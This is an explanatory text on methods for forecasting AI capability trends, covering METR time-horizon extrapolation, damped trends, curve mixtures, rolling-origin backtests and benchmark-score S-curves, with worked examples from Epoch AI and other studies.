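The method can also handle uneven gaps between observations by letting more shocks accumulate over longer ones. But it needs three noise sizes, and a short series rarely has enough data to separate them. The fit often sets one of them to zero, which makes the range too narrow. With METR's series, a forecaster can take the measurement noise from the published confidence intervals and estimate only the other two.

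Exponential smoothing updates the level and slope with each new observation, giving older data less and less weight. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) added a damping parameter *φ* to the usual version, so that growth fades as the lead time increases. After *τ* periods, the forecast is

level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*τ*) × slope.

In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie later interpreted *φ* as a measure of how persistent the trend is. Forecasters usually keep *φ* between 0.8 and 0.98, according to the textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods*.

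Within those limits, the choice of *φ* greatly affects the forecast for a steep trend. Suppose time horizons double every four months and the forecast uses monthly steps. With *φ* = 0.9, all future growth equals nine months of growth at the present pace, so the time horizon levels off just below five times its current value. With *φ* = 0.98, it equals 49 months of growth, and the limit is almost 5,000 times the current value. A dozen points close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale contain little information about *φ*.

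ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts each change in a series from earlier changes and earlier forecast errors. The random walk with drift is the simplest version that has a trend, and Farmer and Lafond's version with *θ* is the next simplest. ARIMA normally needs evenly spaced data. If a forecaster fills the gaps between AI releases by interpolation, neighbouring values will move together, and the model will be fitted to autocorrelation that the interpolation created.

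Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series* explains that the number of observations a method needs depends on its number of parameters and the noise in the data. *12.7 Forecasting very short time series* warns that, for very short series, a model with more than one or two parameters will forecast poorly. Holding back data for a test is also difficult, so the chapter suggests the AICc, a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter. However, the AICc approximates the error one step ahead, so it provides little information about the error three years ahead.

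Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty, since many of their series had only 15 or 20 points. They gave every technology the same *θ* and estimated it from all the series together. Someone with 15 to 30 AI models can estimate a drift and one noise size, but has to get any other parameter from outside the series.

### METR's range of dates for a one-month time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used their slope to forecast when an AI model would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, which they defined as 167 working hours. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, so one month was eight doublings away. At 218 days per doubling, a simple extrapolation gives a date 4.8 years after o1's release, in the autumn of 2029.

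This date is much more sensitive to the slope than to the level. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would come 4.8 years later. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, the date would come only 0.6 years later, the time needed for one more doubling.

To get a range, they randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source of error, refitted the line each time and recorded the date when it crossed one month. They resampled the tasks, the attempts at each task and the AI models. They also multiplied the human times by random errors and tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the success curve. Resampling the tasks and attempts moved the date most. The combined 80% range ran from late 2028 to early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029.

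Using only AI models from 2024 and 2025 changed the result more than most of these variations did. Half of the probability then fell in 2027 and early 2028. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this version because it used only six models.

The range Kwa and colleagues give is for the date when the fitted line will cross the threshold. It leaves out future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work, the two things they say account for most of their uncertainty. It also leaves out lasting shocks like those in a random walk, so it is closer to a confidence interval for a date than to a prediction interval for an event.

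Such a range can quickly become outdated as new data come in. The least-squares line through the six values up to November 2025 crosses 167 hours in October 2027, about a year before METR's range begins. The earlier date is due partly to the newer task suite and to leaving out the AI models before GPT-4, and partly to faster growth.

Assuming that shocks last rather than fade also raises the forecast chance of a long delay. In the worked example, the chance that the record will still be below one month in November 2028, three years after the forecast origin, is 4% with the fixed trend and 27% with the random walk.

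### Mixing several curves

One way to include uncertainty about the shape is to give each curve *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with all weights adding to 1, and average the probabilities:

*P*(event) = *w*₁*P*₁(event) + *w*₂*P*₂(event) + …

The fixed trend gives a 96% chance that the record exceeds one month by November 2028, the random walk gives 73%, and an S-curve that levels off below one month gives zero. The combined chance is 77% if these three forecasts are weighted 50%, 40% and 10%, and 60% if they are weighted 40%, 30% and 30%.

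Averaging the limits of the separate ranges is not the same thing, and it can hide the disagreement between curves. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

Σ*w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ*w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ̄*)².

The first sum is the average variance within the curves. The second is the spread of their central forecasts *μ*ᵢ around the weighted average *μ̄*. In the earlier example with a one-hour starting time horizon, the straight line and the quadratic gave 8 and 10.2 hours after one year. If both get equal weight, their disagreement alone adds an error of about a factor of 1.1. After three years, they gave 512 and 9,500 hours, and that error grows to a factor of 4.3.

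Mixing methods often improves the central forecast too. On 756 quarterly series from a forecasting competition, *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* found that the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing beat both methods by 2 to 5% at every lead time shown. But each method's own intervals were too narrow, and averaging the central forecasts doesn't widen them.

A forecaster can weight methods for quarterly series by checking which did best on hundreds of similar series, but nobody has hundreds of past AI trends to check. Checking curves against past data can rule out a bad one, but it couldn't choose between Moss's four shapes, one of which almost never reached a month. The *AI 2027* forecasters also relied on judgement when they gave their superexponential curve 45%.

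A forecaster can add a trend break to the mixture as another curve, with a slope that changes at an uncertain date. Kwa and colleagues thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring the one-month date closer. They left this effect out of their range because estimating it was beyond the scope of their paper. A forecaster who includes it has to choose the size of the change, its likely date and the curve's weight, and should publish all three along with the forecast without the break.

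## Backtesting a method on data it has not seen

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. METR defends its exponential trend partly by showing that it fits time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid also fitted its data closely, but a new AI model far exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling within three months of the last data point. In both cases, the fit was judged on the same data used to produce the curve. A backtest instead evaluates a curve only on data from after the forecast origin.

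### The procedure

1. Choose a forecast origin in the past.
2. Fit the curve using only data available by that date.
3. Forecast the values at set lead times, such as 3, 6 and 12 months.
4. When a later measurement exists for one of those dates, record the error.
5. Move the origin forward, usually to the next data point, and refit the curve with the new data included.
6. Repeat until the data run out, then average the errors separately for each lead time.

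*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this a rolling-origin evaluation. A fixed-origin evaluation stops after step 4. With a single series, it gives only one error per lead time, and that error may reflect an unusual period. Errors need to be averaged separately for each lead time because a forecast one month ahead depends mostly on the last measurement, while one three years ahead depends mostly on the slope.

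The forecaster also has to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window keeps everything, so each refit uses more points than the last. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest points as new ones arrive, which lets the slope adapt faster but leaves fewer points to estimate it from. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, and nearly every series in AI is short.

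Many studies test a method by hiding randomly chosen data points instead of the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian did this when they re-estimated METR's time horizons, which suits that purpose because the estimates don't use release dates. But it is a poor test of a trend forecast, because a curve fitted to data from 2023 and 2025 only has to fill a gap to predict a hidden point from mid-2024. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend random splits for short series, but only if the forecaster deals with trends and with errors that carry over from one observation to the next.

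### Measuring the error

For quantities that grow exponentially, the natural error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome:

*e* = log₂(forecast) − log₂(outcome).

An error of +1 means that the forecast was twice the outcome, and −1 means that it was half. Percentages would call the first error 100% and the second 50%, although both are one doubling. The root mean square error (RMSE) summarises *n* such errors:

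RMSE = √((*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)/*n*).

Taking the square root returns the result to the original unit, so an RMSE of 0.5 doublings means a typical error of a factor of 1.4. The mean signed error is also worth reporting, because it shows whether a method is usually too high or too low. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that taking logarithms makes errors on exponential series look small.

A method's RMSE is judged against that of a baseline. The simplest baseline is the no-change, or naive, forecast, which predicts that the last measured value will stay the same. If a series is a random walk without drift, no method can beat this forecast except by luck. A second baseline extends the line through the two latest points. A method's relative error is its RMSE divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means that the method did better.

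A forecast of no change is a very weak baseline for a steadily rising series. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a method's relative error can then look excellent only because the baseline did badly. A forecaster who proposes a hyperbola should therefore also compare it with a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Charts are a poor substitute for these numbers. A plot of no-change forecasts, each equal to the latest value, is a copy of the actual series shifted slightly to the right. It looks accurate because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap.

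### A forecast from April 2025

In METR's January 2026 figures, the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had one of 121 minutes. The time horizon doubled 5.1 times in those 764 days, or about once every 150 days. Extending that trend gives about 340 minutes for 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and about 475 minutes for 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and, after its March correction, 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.

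METR had also published a slower trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, based on data since 2019. It has given this doubling time as both 207 and 212 days, and the table uses 207. All four forecasts start from o3. The last slope uses the two latest records, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which imply a doubling time of 50 days.

| Method | Opus 4.5 (measured: 320 minutes) | Opus 4.6 (measured: 719 minutes) | RMSE in doublings | Relative to no change |
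|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from GPT-4 to o3 (150 days) | 340 | 475 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| METR's longer trend (207 days) | 255 | 325 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| No change | 121 | 121 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Last slope continued (50 days) | 2,560 | 7,000 | 3.15 | 1.52 |

The 150-day trend came within 6% for Opus 4.5 and was 34% too low for Opus 4.6. The 207-day trend was too low both times. But METR's confidence intervals run from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and, as Lee reports, from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Both trend forecasts lie inside both intervals, so measurement error alone could explain the difference in their accuracy. The no-change and last-slope forecasts lie outside both. These two outcomes are good evidence that time horizons kept growing, and that they did not keep growing at the pace of the jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, but they don't show whether 150 or 207 days was the better estimate.

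Two outcomes are also too few to test a prediction interval. Suppose one forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, and another's contain it only half the time. The chance of two hits is 64% for the first and 25% for the second, so two hits would favour the first by only 2.6 to 1. Two misses would be more informative, because their chances are 4% and 25%. Both calculations assume independent outcomes, but these two are not independent, because the same company made both AI models, METR tested them on the same tasks, and both forecasts started from the same uncertain value for o3, which had an interval of 74 to 201 minutes.

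The forecast error for Opus 4.6 depends on which measurement counts as the outcome. METR first published a figure of about 14.5 hours, which would make the 475-minute forecast 45% too low. Its figure for the private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the same forecast 10% too high. Forecasters have to choose the measurement in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the forecast look more accurate.

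Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests another reason for caution about the near-perfect result for Opus 4.5. About three of the five doublings between GPT-4 and o3 were below 30 minutes, a range in which tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI models. If underlying progress had continued at the same pace, the line should have predicted time horizons that were too long once models passed that range. Underlying progress may have sped up at about the right time to offset this, in which case the line was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out.

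### Moving the origin forward

The next table repeats the forecast from each record in METR's January figures given earlier. Each forecast starts from the time horizon of the AI model at the origin and uses the doubling time between the first GPT-4 and that model. This method is the same as a random walk with drift. Forecasts are in minutes, rounded to the nearest five.

| Forecast origin | Doubling time (days) | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
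|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 | 75 | 115 | 180 | 240 |
| o3 | 149 | – | 205 | 340 | 475 |
| GPT-5 | 148 | – | – | 355 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 151 | – | – | – | 445 |
| Measured | – | 121 | 214 | 320 | 719 |

Forecasts starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been too low every time, by 39% for o3 and 67% for Opus 4.6. From o3 onwards, the estimated doubling time hardly changed, and the forecasts for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were within about 12%. The April 2025 origin used above was therefore lucky. Starting only 51 days earlier, the same method would have forecast 180 minutes for Opus 4.5.

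All four forecasts for Opus 4.6 were too low. Even the latest, made 73 days ahead, was 38% too low. An error in the slope has little time to build up over 73 days, so most of that miss must come from an unusually large gain or from noise in one of the two measurements.

Some of these forecasts could not have been made at the time, because METR added some AI models to the series weeks after their release. According to its update log, METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, 39 days after release. It added Opus 4.5 on 19 December, so a forecast for Opus 4.6 that used this measurement would have had a lead time of 48 days instead of 73. The series will also allow few more tests of this kind, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this task suite, and the line from GPT-4 to o3 reaches 16 hours in July 2026.

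### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran the most thorough published backtest of AI trends to test whether progress had accelerated. It used four metrics. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an older result for GPT-3.5, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built for the study from several tests, including FrontierMath and a mock AIME. The fourth was a similar index of WeirdML V2 results.

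Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric by least squares. Here *y* is the score, *t* is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are parameters.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning AI models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One straight line, or two that meet at a break, whichever scores better after a penalty for extra parameters |
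| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) |

The time horizons were already logarithms, so the straight line represents ordinary exponential growth, and the exponential curve represents growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. OpenAI released the first reasoning AI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

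Epoch AI tested every combination of metric and curve on the four selections of data points described earlier: records at release, main named releases, and two daily versions of the record. It used an expanding window, with the first forecast origin in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve started with at least four or five points. After each fit, Epoch AI calculated the RMSE for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, then added one observation and refitted the curve. It chose in advance to use six months as the main lead time, because that was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test on a short history. For the two release-based selections, it also calculated a version of the error that weights each day equally, so that a month with many releases would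 not dominate the average.

In the stability test, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve ranked first only because of a few data points. It removed each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in the daily versions, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

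The reasoning split forecast best overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning AI models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The study found strong evidence against a single straight line, but it couldn't determine one growth rate because several of the accelerating curves also forecast well on each metric. According to a later Epoch AI page, the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year for reasoning AI models and 6 for the rest, also a two- to threefold difference.

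A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML measures different abilities, because an AI model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on those conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break in the trend. The other three metrics consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be weaker in other kinds of work.

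Epoch AI restricted all five smooth candidate curves other than the straight line to bending upwards, and it included no S-curve. Only the piecewise line and the reasoning split could have shown a slowdown. The study is good evidence on whether progress had been steady or accelerating up to early 2026, but it wasn't designed to detect a trend that was levelling off.

The data also can't establish the cause as clearly as the winning curve's name suggests. Epoch AI notes that companies started using more computing power to run their AI models, and more reinforcement learning to train them, at about the same time as reasoning appeared. Its separate analysis of the ECI dates the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

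### Revised data

The April 2025 forecast above used figures that METR did not publish until January 2026. On the older task suite, which METR was using in April 2025, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and o3 had one of 94 minutes. The line through those two points doubles every 185 days and gives 216 minutes for Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes on that suite. The forecast was therefore 25% too low with the data available at the time, compared with 6% too high with the revised data. The revision improved the backtest because it made the past trend steeper, and so closer to what happened next.

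The remedy is to rebuild the data as they stood at each forecast origin, including revisions, as the review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends. The forecaster also has to score each forecast on the version of the test it was based on. METR makes this possible by publishing the results of both task suites and a log of its updates. Without an archive, the forecaster can at least run the backtest on two versions of the series and report both results. Kinniment and colleagues' update of November 2026 provides a third version.

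Leakage is harder to prevent when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include the outcomes. Removing later dates from its instructions doesn't remove what it has already learned. The review describes testing such forecasters on questions that are still unresolved, though each question can be used only once.

### Metrics invented after the fact

Nobody could have forecast a time horizon in 2022, because Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure only in March 2025. Researchers who design a metric also know how AI has developed up to then, and they are more likely to publish a metric that shows a clear trend than one that doesn't. A backtest over the earlier years therefore uses a metric that may have been selected partly because its trend over those years was clear. The same applies to the ECI, which Ho and colleagues described in December 2025, and even more to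 a mathematics index built in 2026 to compare trends.

To deal with this, a forecaster can report the errors from before and after the metric's publication separately and give more weight to the later ones. All four outcomes in the rolling-origin table came after March 2025, which counts in the table's favour. But METR chose the tasks for the January 2026 version after three of the four AI models had come out. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation, which puts time horizons at 17 weeks in October 2028, will be a cleaner test because they published both the metric and the forecast years before the outcome.

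### Candidates chosen with hindsight

In the example, the line started from the first GPT-4. The November 2023 version had almost the same time horizon, 3.6 minutes, and was an equally defensible starting point. A line from that version to o3 doubles every 104 days instead of every 150, and forecasts 530 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 870 minutes for Opus 4.6. This makes the Opus 4.5 forecast much worse than before and the Opus 4.6 forecast better. An analyst who tries both lines and reports only the one with the smaller error will overstate how well the method works.

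Trying many curves makes it more likely that one does well by luck. If each of eight independent curves has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 57%. Real curves resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but the best curve's measured error is still likely to be too low.

The reasoning split clearly relies on hindsight. At the first forecast origins, January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI, there were no reasoning AI models to fit the second line to, and few forecasters would have thought to divide the data that way. The result therefore describes what changed better than it measures how well anyone could have forecast it. A forecaster who uses the split now has to assume that no further change of method will start a third line.

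One remedy is to fix the list of curves, the data selection and the main lead time before looking at any errors, as Epoch AI did with its six-month lead time. Another is to make the choice of curve part of the backtest. At each origin, the forecaster picks the curve with the smallest forecast error so far and scores only that curve's next forecast. The average error then includes the extra error from sometimes picking the wrong curve.

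Neither helps if the forecaster already knows how the series turned out. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tests, describes two designs that avoid this. The organiser can keep the later data secret, or forecasters can submit their forecasts before the outcome exists. With secret data, the organiser has to limit how often people can submit, and forecasters can't see where their method fails. Secrecy is also rarely possible for AI trends, because the data are public. Submitting in advance means waiting months for a result, but it is the only complete protection against hindsight.

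### Overlapping windows

The rolling-origin table contains ten forecasts but only four outcomes. Opus 4.6 is the outcome for four of them, so if its measurement was too high by luck, all four errors are too large for the same reason. Every forecast also uses the same starting value for GPT-4. Treating the ten errors as independent will therefore give far too narrow a range for the average error.

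Epoch AI's study has the same limitation. The time between the first forecast origin and the study's publication fits four separate six-month periods for time horizons, three each for the ECI and mathematics, and two for WeirdML. Adding an observation and refitting the curves produces more errors to average but adds very little new history. The stability test shows whether the ranking depends on one data point, but it doesn't solve this problem because every rerun uses the same few years.

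A forecaster should report the number of separate outcomes and non-overlapping periods next to the number of forecasts. If the series is long enough, the forecaster can use only forecasts made at least one lead time apart, or resample the errors in blocks of neighbouring errors. With two to four periods, neither method gives a reliable range, and it is better to add other series. Farmer and Lafond could test their error formula at lead times of up to 20 years only because they had data on 53 technologies. Forecasters can do this on a smaller scale with the dozens of AI benchmarks, though progress on all of them comes from the same AI models.

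Even with more series, a backtest can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a sudden break comes after the test period, even a careful rolling-origin evaluation will greatly underestimate the error. A prediction interval should therefore be at least as wide as the typical backtest error, with room added for a break.

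## Forecasting scores on a single benchmark

Time horizons and ECI scores have no fixed upper limit, but a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. People still ask for forecasts of single benchmarks, because a score on a test of hacking or bug-fixing has a more definite meaning than a rating of general ability.

### Why early scores say so little

Benchmark questions differ in difficulty. Weak AI models can answer only the few easiest ones, so early improvements barely raise the score. The score rises fastest when models start to answer the many questions of medium difficulty, and slows again when only the hardest remain. If ability rises steadily, the score follows the same kind of S-curve over time that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons, but with a ceiling *L* of at most 100%.

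If *L* is exactly 100%, the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line, so two scores are enough to draw the curve. Suppose the best AI model got 2% on a 100-question test six months ago and gets 4% today. The curve through those scores reaches 50% 27 months from now. With one more right answer today, it would get there in 19 months, and with one fewer, in 50. If the two scores were instead 30% and 45%, it would get there in 1.4 months with one more right answer today and in 2.4 months with one fewer.

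### Where the real ceiling lies

Some questions have a wrong answer key or an automatic check that rejects correct solutions. If these questions make up 8% of a test, even a perfect AI model should score about 92%.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers checked beforehand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites analyses that put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, and reports that at least one AI model has solved 87% of the problems in Epoch AI's runs. These figures put the highest achievable score between 87% and 95%, although OpenAI later found more flaws than those analyses had and abandoned the benchmark in February 2026.

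Assuming the wrong ceiling for an S-curve causes the largest forecast errors late in a benchmark's use. Suppose the record score rises from 40% to 62% in six months. The table shows forecasts from two S-curves that pass through both scores but have different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | After 6 months | After 1 year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| 92% | 78% | 86% | 92% |

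A forecast that the score will pass 95% is therefore a claim about the quality of the questions as much as about AI. As with time horizons, forecasters can't determine the ceiling from the scores alone until the scores begin to level off.

### Predicting scores from computing power

Early forecasts predicted benchmark scores from computing power instead of dates. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises work by David Owen, who published the full paper in 2024. Owen fitted S-curves to the scores of 36 AI models of different sizes on two large collections of questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU. He then hid the results of the models trained with the most computing power and predicted them from the rest.

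Predictions of the combined scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by 6 percentage points on average. Single tasks were much less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors because AI models went abruptly from failing the task to passing it. In a combined score, many such jumps happen at different points and add up to a smooth curve. Owen also found that low early scores were a poor guide to later scores.

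Computing power alone predicts benchmark scores badly across companies, since some turn it into ability more efficiently than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore used a measure of ability to link computing power to scores. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between AI models, to the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks. The first combination, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family of models, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power, but each family had its own line.

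Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves relating ability to scores on harder tests, using only weaker AI models, and predicted how stronger models would score. Curves fitted to models that did much worse than GPT-4 predicted its results on two tests of AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models. The predictions held up well, which is stronger evidence than a backtest because nobody could have tuned the curves to those results.

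But this predicts what an AI model of a given ability would score, not when such a model will arrive. Forecasting a date from computing power requires compute figures, which Costa found are missing for most closed AI models. Owen's method can't plot those models without them. Ruan and colleagues could place GPT-4 by its benchmark scores, but not by its training compute.

### The two-step method

A forecaster without compute figures can use the release date instead. The first step extends the trend in a general measure of ability:

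*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ + *bt*.

The second step converts ability into a score with the ECI's formula, in which *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, but with *L* as the ceiling:

score = *L* / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here is an example with invented numbers. The best AI model today has an ability of 150 and scores 38% on a benchmark released six months ago. The best model at the time of release had an ability of 144 and scored 25%. The frontier has long risen by 12 points a year. The benchmark's designers also tested two weaker models, with abilities of 130 and 140, which scored 8% and 18%. An S-curve with *L* = 100%, *α* = 0.1 and *D* = 155 fits all four scores to within one percentage point.

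| | Today | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 150 | 162 | 174 | 186 |
| Two-step forecast | 38% | 67% | 87% | 96% |
| Straight line through the two records | 38% | 64% | 90% | 116% |

Substituting the first formula into the second gives another S-curve in time, with a steepness of *αb*, or 1.2 a year here. Fitting that curve directly to the two record scores would also have given a forecast of 67% after one year. But the two-step method uses more data. It estimates the growth rate from years of ability scores, including those from before the benchmark existed, and the slope from every AI model tested on the benchmark, including those that never set a record.

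This makes the two-step forecast less sensitive to luck. If today's best AI model had scored 42% by chance, the direct S-curve's forecast for one year ahead would rise by 10 points, and the two-step forecast by only about 4.

Errors in the ability forecast affect the score most in the middle of the curve. If the ability forecast could be off by 5 points either way, the score could range from 55% to 77% after one year, but only from 80% to 92% after two. So a small miss near the ceiling is weak evidence that the forecaster got the underlying trend right.

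Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expected the ECI to reach 169 by the end of the year, which corresponded to about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. She lowered the 85% to perhaps 80% because progress would probably slow near saturation. The S-curve already includes that slowdown, so a further reduction makes sense only if the ceiling is below 100%. Both percentages must refer to a corrected version of those tiers, because Epoch AI counts 57% as a perfect score on the flawed first version.

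### Six methods compared

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the main backtest of the two-step method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted scores from release date or training compute, either directly or by first predicting PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. People on that site pick the better of two AI models' answers, and the ratings are calculated from these wins and losses, as in chess.

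Pimpale and colleagues used results from 38 AI models on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA. They sorted the AI models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first from all the earlier groups. The table gives the RMSE for record-setting AI models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
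|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that started from dates had smaller errors when they used an intermediate measure of ability. This result comes from three test periods with few record-holders in each, and a gap as small as 8.2 versus 9.5 could easily be noise.

Release date is a useful predictor only for frontier models, because companies also release small models that score lower. In a separate test on all the models, release date was the worst of the four predictors, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 6.8 for PC-1.

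Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, even though PC-1 had done slightly better, because almost every leading AI model had an Elo rating, while many lacked some of the scores that PC-1 needs. Elo ratings also can't saturate. But they only compare AI models within one pool, so a rating forecast for next year is meaningful only relative to today's AI models.

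### The forecasts for January 2026

They then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (METR's machine-learning problems). These tests differed greatly from the benchmarks in the backtest, which mostly consisted of questions rather than long practical tasks.

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the AI model tools and organises its work. Pimpale and colleagues built a simple scaffold with two command lines, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with it, and 62% with the best specialised scaffold on the public leaderboard. They therefore made two forecasts, one from results with their own scaffold and one that added the best public results. For RE-Bench they had only METR's data on eight models.

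The outcomes in the last column are those that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best at end of 2024 | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, specialised scaffold | Best at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench Verified outcome is closely comparable to what the specialised forecast predicted, which was the best public result with any scaffold. Anthropic measured 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on all 500 problems, averaged over five runs. The forecast was 6 points too high. Assuming no change from the 72% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024 would have been 9 points too low, so the method only narrowly beat the simplest baseline.

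Other forecasters also overshot on this benchmark. The median respondent in a survey predicted 88%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems held scores down to 80%, but they could matter even if they set a higher ceiling. In the earlier example, a 92% ceiling lowered a one-year forecast by 5 points. The S-curve also assumes that very hard questions are as rare as very easy ones, but a real test may have more very hard ones.

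For the simple scaffold, the nearest comparison is in *AI in 2025*, which puts both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at 74% on SWE-bench late that year. Anthropic's comparison gives them higher scores, 76.2% and 80.9%, which suggests that the 74% results came from a plainer set-up. The forecast of 54% was probably much too low, though an exact check would require running those models with the original scaffold. Specialised scaffolds had nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but by late 2025 they seem to have added only a few points. The specialised forecast may have been too high for the same reason, since it extrapolated from growth that had come partly from better scaffolds.

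On Cybench, the specialised forecast was 16 points too low. As Cotra noted, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Including the missing task would make the score either 80% or 82.5%. Larger changes to the task set matter more. On a set of 35 tasks, the notes page *Cybench* lists 89% for the same model and 100% for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Pimpale and colleagues had observed that specialised scaffolds made little difference on Cybench, probably because few people had tried to raise scores on it. Their forecast in effect assumed that this would continue.

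The RE-Bench forecast can't be fairly compared with the result. The benchmark's scores are scaled so that 1 equals a strong human solution. Pimpale and colleagues estimate the maximum score at 1.67, and Epoch AI estimates it at 1.82. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five, and counted the best attempt on all but one of those tasks. The forecast of 0.73 was for an agent without this extra computing time, so the gap of 0.40 overstates the forecast's error by an unknown amount.

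Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the recent practice of letting AI models compute for longer before answering. Apollo Research, where some of them worked, added that several authors thought the estimates too conservative. The estimates were too conservative for Cybench, and probably for the simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, but not for the best public score on SWE-bench Verified.

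### When to use two steps

The two-step method is most useful for a new benchmark with only one or two record scores, provided AI models of widely varying ability have been tested on it with the same scaffold. The measure of ability should have a longer history than the benchmark. The ECI now does, but the forecaster should recalculate it without the target benchmark, as Pimpale and colleagues did with PC-1, so that the benchmark's scores aren't used to predict themselves.

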